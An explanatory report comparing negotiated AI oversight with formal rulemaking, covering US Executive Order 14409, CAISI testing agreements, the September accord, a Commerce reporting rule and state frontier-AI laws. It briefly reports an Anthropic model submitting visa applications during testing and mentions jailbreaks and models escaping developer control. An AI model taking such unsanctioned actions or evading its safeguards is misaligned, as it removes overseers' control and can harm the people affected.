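# Overseeing AI by agreement or by formal rule: flexibility, legitimacy and industry trust

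## What is the difference between oversight by agreement and oversight by rule?

Governments oversee AI to learn what AI systems can do and to limit the harm they may cause. They have two main ways to do this. In oversight by agreement, officials negotiate terms that AI companies choose to accept. In oversight by rule, a legislature or an agency makes binding rules for the companies through a legal procedure. The US federal government has mostly used agreements. In *Executive Order 14409* (2026), President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary review of new models, and in September 2026 six companies signed the September accord, a page of safety promises, at the White House. The European Union has relied more on binding rules, with a statute called the AI Act.

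Both routes mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) describes them as able to reason through complex problems, write software and power agents that use digital tools on their own. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software for someone to patch can also find it for a thief. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which briefs US lawmakers, compares advanced AI to sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics, which also have both civilian and military uses.

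The developer of a new AI model usually knows far more about it than officials do, and even the developer learns some of what the model can do only by testing it. There is also no obvious regulator. The law professor Gary Marchant (2019) pointed out in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that AI cuts across industries and agencies, and that some of its risks fall outside every existing agency's jurisdiction.

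### What a government wants from oversight

At a minimum, a government wants information. *Article 55* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety or society) to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Other governments ask for information but don't require it.

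Governments also want to test models themselves because company reports are self-reported. In a pre-release review, government or outside experts test a model before the public can use it, and the time they have to do so is the review window. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does much of this work. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what the underlying model can do.

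Early review gives agencies time to look for dangerous uses before outsiders can try them. But the Congressional Research Service says a voluntary review could miss something if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review window is too short.

Testing a model does not by itself stop its release, so a government may also want the power to delay a release or withdraw a model that is already out. The United States and the European Union differ most sharply on this power. Under Section 3(c) of Trump's order, as published in the Federal Register, the model-review provisions cannot be read as authorising mandatory licences or permits for new models. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* describes the European Commission's power to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider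 that refuses. American officials still have some means of intervening, though. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

### From private contact to statute

Several forms of oversight fall between an informal request and an act of Congress. They differ in who writes the terms and in what a company risks by ignoring them.

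| Form | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private contact | Often nobody; officials and company staff talk | Nobody | Lost goodwill | Hardly anyone, since outsiders rarely hear of it |
| Signed agreement | A government body and a company | Usually neither side in law | One side complains, renegotiates or leaves | The two parties; outsiders usually have no case to bring |
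| Public commitment | Companies, often together with officials | The signatories, in honour only | Bad publicity, and possibly a deception case | Critics and journalists; courts rarely come into it |
| Code of practice with legal effect | Experts, with companies and others, under a statute | The statute binds every provider in scope; the code guides those who sign | A harder job proving compliance, then the statute's penalties | A company can decline to sign, and can contest a penalty in court |
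| Agency rule | An agency, within powers from a legislature | Everyone in the rule's scope | Fines, orders or other sanctions | People and firms whom the rule harms, in court |
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone in the statute's scope | The penalties in the statute | Those it affects, in the US mainly on constitutional grounds |

An oversight agreement is a set of terms for reviewing or controlling AI that a government negotiates with companies and that no law compels them to accept. It may be a private memorandum or a public pledge. One published example is the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It runs for 36 months and promises the UK's AI Security Institute priority technical access to the company's frontier models. It is "voluntary, not legally binding", and taking part should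 neither help nor harm the company when it competes for government contracts.

The American equivalents began in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Neither memorandum was legally binding, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The Congressional Research Service adds that they did not provide for public transparency about the testing or cover every frontier developer.

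A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to act in a certain way, and breaking it carries no legal penalty of its own. The September accord is a one-page example that states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International points out in *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Because such promises are public, customers and journalists can hold a company to them. Regulators sometimes can too, and Marchant counts government action against unfair or deceptive business practices among the indirect ways to enforce them.

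A code of practice combines elements of agreement and rule. Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's code for general-purpose AI, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to Malta's data protection authority in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it bind providers whether or not they sign. The European Commission accepts adherence to the code as a way to show compliance. This route involves less paperwork and gives providers more legal certainty than the alternatives.

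Agency rules bind a company whether or not it consents. Formal rulemaking means making binding rules by a procedure that the law sets in advance. (American administrative lawyers also use the phrase for a rare, much narrower procedure that resembles a trial.) The usual US procedure is notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, answers them and issues a final rule. The rule may then face judicial review, in which a court examines it and can set it aside. An agency can regulate only where a legislature has given it authority, which is a serious limit for AI because it fits so few existing mandates. A legislature can fill the gap with a statute if enough of its members agree on one.

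### Making a norm and binding a company

How a norm came about and whether it binds anyone are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Negotiation tends to go with promises and legal procedure with penalties, but this need not be the case.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, negotiated commitments can become binding. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with a provider if it has concerns about the provider's model. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action (the data-protection firm DATUREX reprints the 2024 wording). American regulators do something similar when they settle a case by consent order. In both cases, the company helps write the terms and faces legal consequences if it breaks them.

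A formal process can also produce a framework that binds no one. Congress directed NIST by statute to produce a framework for managing AI risks, and NIST sought public comment on drafts before publishing it in 2023. The framework is still voluntary, and the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) lists it as soft law. UNESCO's Recommendation on AI Ethics falls in between. Member states must report periodically on how they carry it out, but it has no legal sanction behind it, as BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* explains.

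Commitments, guidance and most codes are soft law, the general name for norms that aim to guide conduct without being legally enforceable. *Soft law 2.0* calls legislation and regulation "hard law". Both labels describe only legal force, not how open the drafting was or how many people had a say in it.

Even the type of document is a poor guide to whether oversight is by agreement or by rule. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as mandatory because it placed requirements on companies. Trump's 2026 order is also an executive order, but it directs government agencies and leaves developers free to stay out.

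A company may have no legal duty to accept a review and still feel that it has little choice. Marchant suggests two substitutes for direct enforcement. Insurers can make good AI risk management a condition of coverage, and business partners can insist on certification before they sign a contract. Government is also a large customer, and TechTarget asked whether the 2026 review would be voluntary in practice for vendors that work with federal agencies or are bidding to do so.

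### Yardsticks for comparing them

Three terms in this debate need defining. Speed covers two periods: how long a government takes to get an arrangement working, and how long a review then holds up each model. An arrangement could be fast on one measure and slow on the other. Adjustability is how easily a government can change the terms once AI has changed. An official who can tighten the terms in a week can loosen them just as quickly. Compliance is the extent to which companies do what they promised or what the law requires. Measuring it requires terms precise enough to check and evidence that outsiders can see.

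Regulatory capture occurs when regulation shifts to favor the interests of the regulated industry over the public's. Private negotiation gives companies a chance to bring this about, and so does a public procedure if they can afford many more lawyers than the other side.

Legitimacy and trust are harder to tell apart. A process is legitimate to the extent that the people who live with its results, including those who lost the argument, have good reason to accept them. Lawful authority and a fair chance to be heard both help. Trust depends on what people actually expect. A company trusts a reviewer when it expects the reviewer to guard its secrets and treat its rivals no better; the public trusts a review when it expects the review to catch real dangers. A process can have one without the other, because a company might be comfortable with a quiet arrangement that the public would reject if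 it knew the terms.

### The case for each

Supporters of agreements point to what Marchant and others call the pacing problem, which is that AI develops faster than traditional regulation can follow. Officials and companies can adopt or revise soft law relatively quickly, try several versions at once, and deal with risks that cross borders or that no agency has authority over. Wang and colleagues criticise how such promises have worked, but grant that they let companies pilot different approaches and aim at something other than minimising legal risk. Testers also need the developer's help to examine an unreleased model properly, and a cooperative developer is likely to give more of it. BIICL describes soft law as a "living laboratory" where governments can try out ideas such as audits before writing them into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported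 that the White House was considering that step for the September accord.

Elon Musk argued for rules in 2017, nine years before his company SpaceX signed the September accord: "Public risks require public oversight." Unlike an agreement, a rule can bind a company that would rather not take part. Wang and colleagues warn that without penalties, a company can decline to join, or can join and change nothing while appearing to act responsibly. Even Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, concedes that it is harder to get companies to follow guidelines that hurt their profits. A rule puts competitors under the same duty, so a careful firm need not fear that a careless one will undercut it. Rulemaking also lets people outside the industry object formally, and go to court if the agency ignores the law. Marchant also grants that traditional regulation generally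 reassures the public in a way that soft law does not.

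## How do the negotiated AI reviews in the United States work?

The United States has three sets of negotiated terms for reviewing frontier AI models. AI companies have been signing testing agreements with CAISI and its predecessor since 2024. In June 2026, Trump's Executive Order 14409 created a separate review channel, run mainly by security agencies, for models that are unusually good at hacking, and the White House later developed the order's outline into the August framework. In the September accord, six companies promised to check their own models more thoroughly. A company can accept one set of terms without the others.

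### Testing agreements with CAISI

The Biden administration founded CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. The first two agreements are separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, and NIST announced more agreements in May 2026. The 2024 memoranda give the government access to new models and provide for joint research on how to measure what a model can do and reduce the risks.

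Companies mostly get advice from the tests. When NIST announced the first agreements, it said the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. A company can ignore the feedback, since the memoranda give CAISI no power to require changes or delay a release, and outsiders may never learn what the testers found.

Companies have reasons to take part anyway. OpenAI points out in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computers and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, none of which a private company can replicate. A developer can ask its own model about nerve agents, but only someone with a security clearance can tell whether the answers come close to anything secret. OpenAI wants these partnerships to be part of the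 federal framework, so it has an interest in praising them, but its point about classified knowledge is hard to dispute.

### The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, after postponing a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The full text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals first with defence against hackers. Section 2 requires agencies to secure their own systems and the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Industry participation in the clearinghouse is voluntary.

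The model review, in Section 3, serves much the same purpose. A model that finds software flaws quickly is most useful to defenders if they get it before attackers do, so the review is partly a safety check and partly a way to give defenders early access.

Three departments had 60 days to design it: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the director of the National Security Agency, or NSA, the electronic intelligence agency) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had to consult several other officials, including the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, even though CAISI has experience testing models.

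Under Section 3(a), the departments develop a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities and choose a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold is a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes the final decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the review.

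A public threshold would show foreign governments what American officials worry about, and a developer could train a model to score just under it. But because the threshold is secret, developers can't look up whether their models qualify. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* advises developers of models with significant cyber capabilities to expect to have to ask the government. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much a company learns about its own model's score.

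### Thirty days before what?

Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model, and can give the government access to such a model. The developer can also help officials choose "trusted partners", outside organisations that get early access to the model.

Under Section 3(b)(ii) of the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the date on which the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". Latham & Watkins and the Congressional Research Service both describe the period this way. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, EDUCAUSE, an association that serves universities' technology staff, instead counts the 30 days back from public release, and does the same for the 90 days in an earlier draft.

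The difference can amount to weeks. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a few banks and utilities on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else on 15 March. Under the order's wording, the government's access could begin on 30 January. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, access would begin on 13 February, only 16 days before the banks and utilities got the model. The word "other" also implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, the first to get access.

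The order's wording leaves developers plenty of room. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offers three still complies. The developer also chooses the date from which the days are counted back, and can move it. The order specifies no date for a model that skips the trusted partners and goes straight to the public, and it sets no minimum gap between partners' early access and public release.

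### Trusted partners, confidentiality and the bar on licensing

The order does not define "trusted partners", as Latham & Watkins note. Under Section 3(b)(iii), the government and the developer select them together, with the aim of promoting "secure innovation" and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Section 2 also directs officials to help certain bodies obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Those bodies are federal agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Many trusted partners seem likely to come from this group. The order has no procedure for resolving disagreements between the developer and the government about whom to select.

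A company that hands over an unreleased model takes a risk, since someone inside an agency could steal it and sell it to a competitor or a foreign government. The order therefore makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The limit on use could, for example, stop an agency that received a model for testing from using it for something else.

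How well these protections work depends on detailed terms that the order left to the framework. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. If an agency leaked a model, the developer could not sue under the order and would need to rely on a contract or some other law. A member of the public also could not use the order to force a review that officials had skipped.

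The bar on mandatory licensing in Section 3(c) limits only what officials can read into the model-review section. It does not protect developers from officials who have another legal basis for stepping in, and Section 5(a) expressly preserves the authority that other laws grant to departments and agencies. A president could also replace the order, and Congress could pass a licensing law regardless of it.

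### What is known of the August framework

The departments' 60 days ran out on 1 August. According to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, the White House convened OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading AI companies on Tuesday 4 August, and the meeting produced the voluntary framework. The White House held the meeting behind closed doors and kept the rulebook private. The public knows of the rulebook mainly through reporters' sources.

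The framework reportedly covers only closed models, which developers run on their own servers, and not open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download. The order did not require this limit, since Section 3 applies to AI models in general. The limit makes some sense if the review is meant to manage a staged release, because a developer that publishes its weights gives up control over who has the model. But a review before release would also be worth more for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies if a danger comes to light later, whereas a developer can switch off a closed model.

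The order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of designing the framework. Without the framework's text, it is harder to establish how they share the work of reviewing a model, or to answer several questions the order left open, such as who may be a trusted partner and whether a CAISI test can replace the NSA's benchmark. Companies that took part in the negotiations may know the answers, but others would have to ask.

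### The September accord

Trump signed the September accord on 29 September 2026 with the heads of five companies (Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI) and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Lists from December name SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes Trump comparing the accord to a constitution, "in a way".

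Press reports use two titles for the agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On the day of the signing, Trump told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as does Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). All three describe the same signing, companies and four commitments, so both titles refer to one document. Webindia123 gives "Joint Commitment" as the title of the signed text, and "White House Accord" is probably the administration's name for the agreement as a whole. Reports also differ on the document's length because it has one page of promises and one page of signatures.

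The accord contained no dates. Trump said on the day of the accord that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, followed in October. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That period ends in mid-February 2027. Clayton and the National Cyber Director run a working group on the accord, according to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

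On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the task force had agreed with the six companies. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the table matches them to the original promises.

| Layer | What each company promised in September | Deadline agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to keep them from hacking into systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
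| Internal team | To empower staff to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive reports from the teams and auditors and see that problems get fixed | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

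"Alignment" here means, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", in the wording Webindia123 quotes, which is a narrower task than judging whether a model is safe. If a company designed a weak control, an auditor could truthfully report that it was working. The value of an audit therefore depends heavily on the standards, and for now each company only has to put minimum internal standards in place. The auditors are also due a month before those standards. The six companies did agree to meet regularly and update their standards and best practices as models improve, which might eventually give auditors a common benchmark.

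The accord also differs from the other arrangements because it involves no government review. None of the four layers gives officials access to a model before its release. The auditors work for the company, and their reports go to the committee of its board.

Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and vice chair of the task force, is building a reporting system that may give officials more information. The Next Web describes it as a source of early warnings about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and similar problems. In a message to AI companies that October, the task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force took its first "action" in response to an incident in which, according to a State Department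 spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. However, the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

### One model from first inquiry to release

Alder is an imagined developer that has signed both the September accord and a testing agreement with CAISI. While training a closed model, its engineers notice that the half-finished version keeps finding serious flaws in common software.

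Alder's own controls should catch this first, because it promised in the accord to monitor cyber capabilities during training. If it has neglected the monitoring, its internal team, auditor and board committee are supposed to notice. If they also fail, the task force can raise the matter with Alder or criticise it in public, but the accord provides no penalty.

Alder can now ask the government whether the model is a covered frontier model, but no one can make it ask. Officials might still hear about the model from CAISI, if Alder has given CAISI early access, or through the new reporting system. They could call Alder and press it to take part. If Alder still refused, they could study the model once it was on sale, as any customer could.

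Suppose Alder does ask. The NSA runs its classified tests and finds the model is over the threshold. If the model were under the threshold, the order's process would end here, though CAISI could keep testing under its own agreement. Designation as a covered frontier model opens the option of a government review before the model goes to trusted partners, but it places no duty on Alder.

Alder may turn that option down, or offer ten days when officials wanted thirty. It may also demand stricter confidentiality terms and withdraw if it doesn't get them. Under Section 3(c), officials cannot respond by making the review a condition of release. They can negotiate or continue the defensive work in Section 2, such as patching federal systems, though they would be preparing for a model they had not examined.

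If Alder grants access, the testers may find that the model can break into software that many hospitals use. They can tell Alder and, as far as the confidentiality terms allow, report the flaw to the clearinghouse so that the software's maker can patch it. They can also recommend that Alder add safeguards or wait to release the model until the patch is out. Alder can refuse, and nothing in the order, the CAISI agreement or the accord gives officials a way to delay the release.

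Next, Alder and the government choose the trusted partners. Alder might want its largest customers to go first, while officials might want rural hospitals and local utilities. Either side can object to a name, but Alder holds the model, so it decides who gets access. If officials dislike the choice, they can try to persuade Alder to add others.

Alder then chooses the day of public release, which could be the day after the partners get access. CAISI can keep testing the model and send Alder more feedback, which Alder may again ignore. If a criminal uses the model to break into a computer, Section 4 of the order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting that person under existing fraud and hacking laws. To take stronger action against Alder itself, officials would need a power that these texts don't provide, and they may have one. In June 2026, the administration required Anthropic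 to suspend access to a model even though the order signed that month made review voluntary.

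## What does formal rulemaking involve, and how far has it reached AI?

Alder, the imagined developer, could refuse every request from officials because no law required it to comply. To make such a request legally binding, a US federal agency must usually go through notice and comment, a process whose core steps Congress set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. No federal agency has a rule in force that requires developers to submit new models for review. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, but these mainly require companies to disclose information.

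### The steps of notice and comment

Formal rulemaking starts with a statute that gives an agency authority. This keeps the largest decisions with legislators, whom voters can remove. But an agency with a new problem may have to wait for Congress or stretch an old statute to cover it.

Staff then draft the rule and a preamble explaining it, often with an estimate of costs and benefits. Under the Regulatory Flexibility Act they have to consider the effect on small businesses, and under the Paperwork Reduction Act they need White House approval to ask ten or more people or firms the same questions. These duties protect firms too small to hire a lobbyist, but they also take a lot of staff time before the public sees the proposal.

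The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews significant rules before an agency proposes them and again before the agency finalizes them. Each review can last 90 days or longer. These reviews let a president stop agencies from issuing contradictory rules, and they give opponents another office to lobby. In January 2025 Trump also told agencies to identify at least ten existing rules to repeal for each new one, though that order exempts national security rules, which might include an AI review.

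Next the agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, citing its legal authority and setting a deadline for comments. Anyone may comment, usually for 30 to 60 days. This gives affected people a chance to be heard and gives the agency facts it lacks, which could be many in the case of AI. But the agency has to read all the comments, and companies hesitate to put trade secrets into a public file.

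When the agency issues the final rule, it must respond to significant comments and give reasons for its choices, so officials can't collect objections and ignore them. Courts also require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. If the agency makes changes that commenters could not have anticipated, it has to propose the rule again. This is fair to commenters, but it makes the rule harder to update when the technology has changed since the proposal.

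A final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days for a major rule, so that companies can prepare. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can use a fast procedure to disapprove the rule by simple majorities, with no filibuster in the Senate. The president must sign the disapproval, or Congress must override a veto. Presidents seldom sign disapprovals of their own agencies' rules, so the act matters most just after a change of president. The act gives elected politicians a late check on rules, but using it has a serious drawback, because the agency then may not issue a "substantially the same" rule unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

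Finally, a person or company that the rule harms can sue. Judges ask whether the agency stayed within its statute, followed the procedure and gave sensible reasons, and they can suspend the rule or strike it down. This protects people from officials who exceed their powers or ignore the evidence, but it leaves the rule's legal status uncertain for a long time. In *Corner Post* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the usual six-year limit on such suits starts when the rule injures the plaintiff, so a start-up founded in 2035 could challenge an AI rule issued in 2027.

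An agency can skip advance notice if it has "good cause", such as an emergency, and military and foreign affairs functions are exempt. Courts tend to read the good-cause exception narrowly, so using it is risky.

### Who has the authority to demand a review?

For AI, the first step is the hardest. *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, helped agencies with ambiguous statutes by requiring judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading even if they would have read the statute differently. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

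In that case, a federal agency had required the owners of some herring boats to carry observers and pay for them. The statute allowed the agency to put observers on boats but was unclear about whether these owners had to pay. The Court held that judges must use independent judgment about what a statute means, and sent the case back to the lower courts. A rule on AI review would raise similar questions about whether the government may place inspectors inside a private business and who must pay for them.

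Agencies keep some discretion after *Loper Bright*. Judges can still find an agency's expertise persuasive, and Congress can still expressly leave a decision to an agency, for instance by telling it to set "appropriate" testing standards. The agency can then choose within limits that the courts enforce. The separate major questions doctrine makes relying on old statutes even riskier. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. A requirement that the government approve each frontier model would be an obvious candidate for this doctrine.

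The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers the best starting point among existing statutes. The president may use it to obtain information, require reports and inspect "premises or property" as needed to administer the act, which covers industry's capacity to supply national defence. A government lawyer could argue that model weights are property and that testing a model counts as inspecting it. A company's lawyer would answer that the provision is for gathering information about industry, and that running thousands of hacking tests on an unreleased product goes well beyond examining records. The case for compulsory reports is strong, while the case for compulsory testing is arguable. The case for delaying a release until the tests are finished is weak because the provision contains no such power. Much of the act, including this provision, expires unless Congress renews it.

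Export control law is stronger in one respect, since the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain technology abroad, and exempts these controls from notice and comment and from most judicial review. In January 2025 the department used this power to control exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The department could in principle make testing a condition of an export licence. But a company that keeps its weights on American servers and sells access to American customers isn't exporting them, and technology that anyone can freely download generally falls outside the controls.

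The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to file reports and can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, but neither power lets it require approval before release. NIST and CAISI are not regulators. Agencies that buy AI have solid authority to require testing in their contracts, but a developer can avoid the requirement by giving up the sale.

Congress can explicitly require approval before a product is sold. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, for example, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. No federal statute sets such a requirement for general-purpose AI models, and after *Loper Bright* an agency would be unwise to rely on judges finding one in existing law.

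### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

The Biden administration tried something more modest in October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of powerful "dual-use" models, those with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls and studies the defence industry, took on the job.

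On 26 January 2024, less than three months after the order, the bureau sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified. It could do this without waiting for a rule because the Defense Production Act allows officials to gather information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". But a survey reaches only the companies that officials think to ask, while a rule would create a continuing duty for any company that crossed a threshold.

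On 11 September 2024 the bureau proposed one, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have covered anyone in the United States who carried out, or planned to carry out within six months, a training run of more than 10²⁶ computational operations. It also covered owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster at that threshold would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs would take longer because they fall short of the maximum.

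Companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have covered everything planned until 15 October. The bureau would then have sent questions about training plans, security, who owned and held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify anything still unclear. After its last reportable activity, it would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

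The bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds at first and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, which is little work for a firm that can afford such a training run. The bureau promised to keep the answers confidential.

None of this would have delayed a model's release. For example, a company that gave notice on 15 April and received questions on 1 May would have had until 31 May to reply, and could have released the model in the meantime. The bureau would have seen the company's test results, but the rule gave it no right to run its own tests or to object to a release.

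The legal argument for the rule depended on defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that military suppliers would build these models into aircraft, signals equipment and cyber defences, so the government needed to know which models existed and whether they were reliable. It also wanted to prepare for enemies using them. When it announced the proposal, the bureau spoke more broadly of ensuring that the technologies met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". A court might have accepted both purposes, since unreliable models would also be a problem for the military. But the rule would have become more vulnerable to legal challenge as its questions moved from military supply toward public safety in general.

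The proposal got through the early steps. The bureau classed it as significant, so the White House had to review it. The bureau also certified that the rule would have little effect on small businesses, and it planned to use a survey form that already had paperwork approval. To protect secrets, it asked commenters to send both a confidential and a public version of their comments.

On the last day of the 30-day public comment period, Chaudhry (2024) submitted *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Chaudhry asked for fuller quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a registry of large collections of chips. If the bureau had gone on to issue a final rule, it would have had to respond to any significant requests. A chip registry was probably too large a change to add without a new proposal.

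The proposed rule was never finalised, according to its entry (2024) in AGORA, an online tracker of AI laws. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The Defense Production Act still allowed the bureau to collect the information, but the president no longer wanted it to. Because the rule had never become final, the government could drop it without going through notice and comment.

### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

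The threshold of 10²⁶ operations has lasted longer than the federal proposal. All three states use it to define a frontier model and place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template, and *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) says the laws appear to be an "intentionally coordinated set". The New York State Senate's text counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward the threshold, so a developer can't stay under it by splitting the work into stages.

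California acted first, with SB-53. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties. Developers must report critical safety incidents and post a report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version in March 2026, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July.

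| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027; framework and audit in January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes, every year |
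| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Power to make further rules | Narrow: the state may recognise equivalent federal standards | Yes, for a new office in the Department of Financial Services | No general power in the act |

These laws define "catastrophic risk" precisely. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.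 Millions of small mistakes in benefit claims would not qualify, however much total harm they caused.

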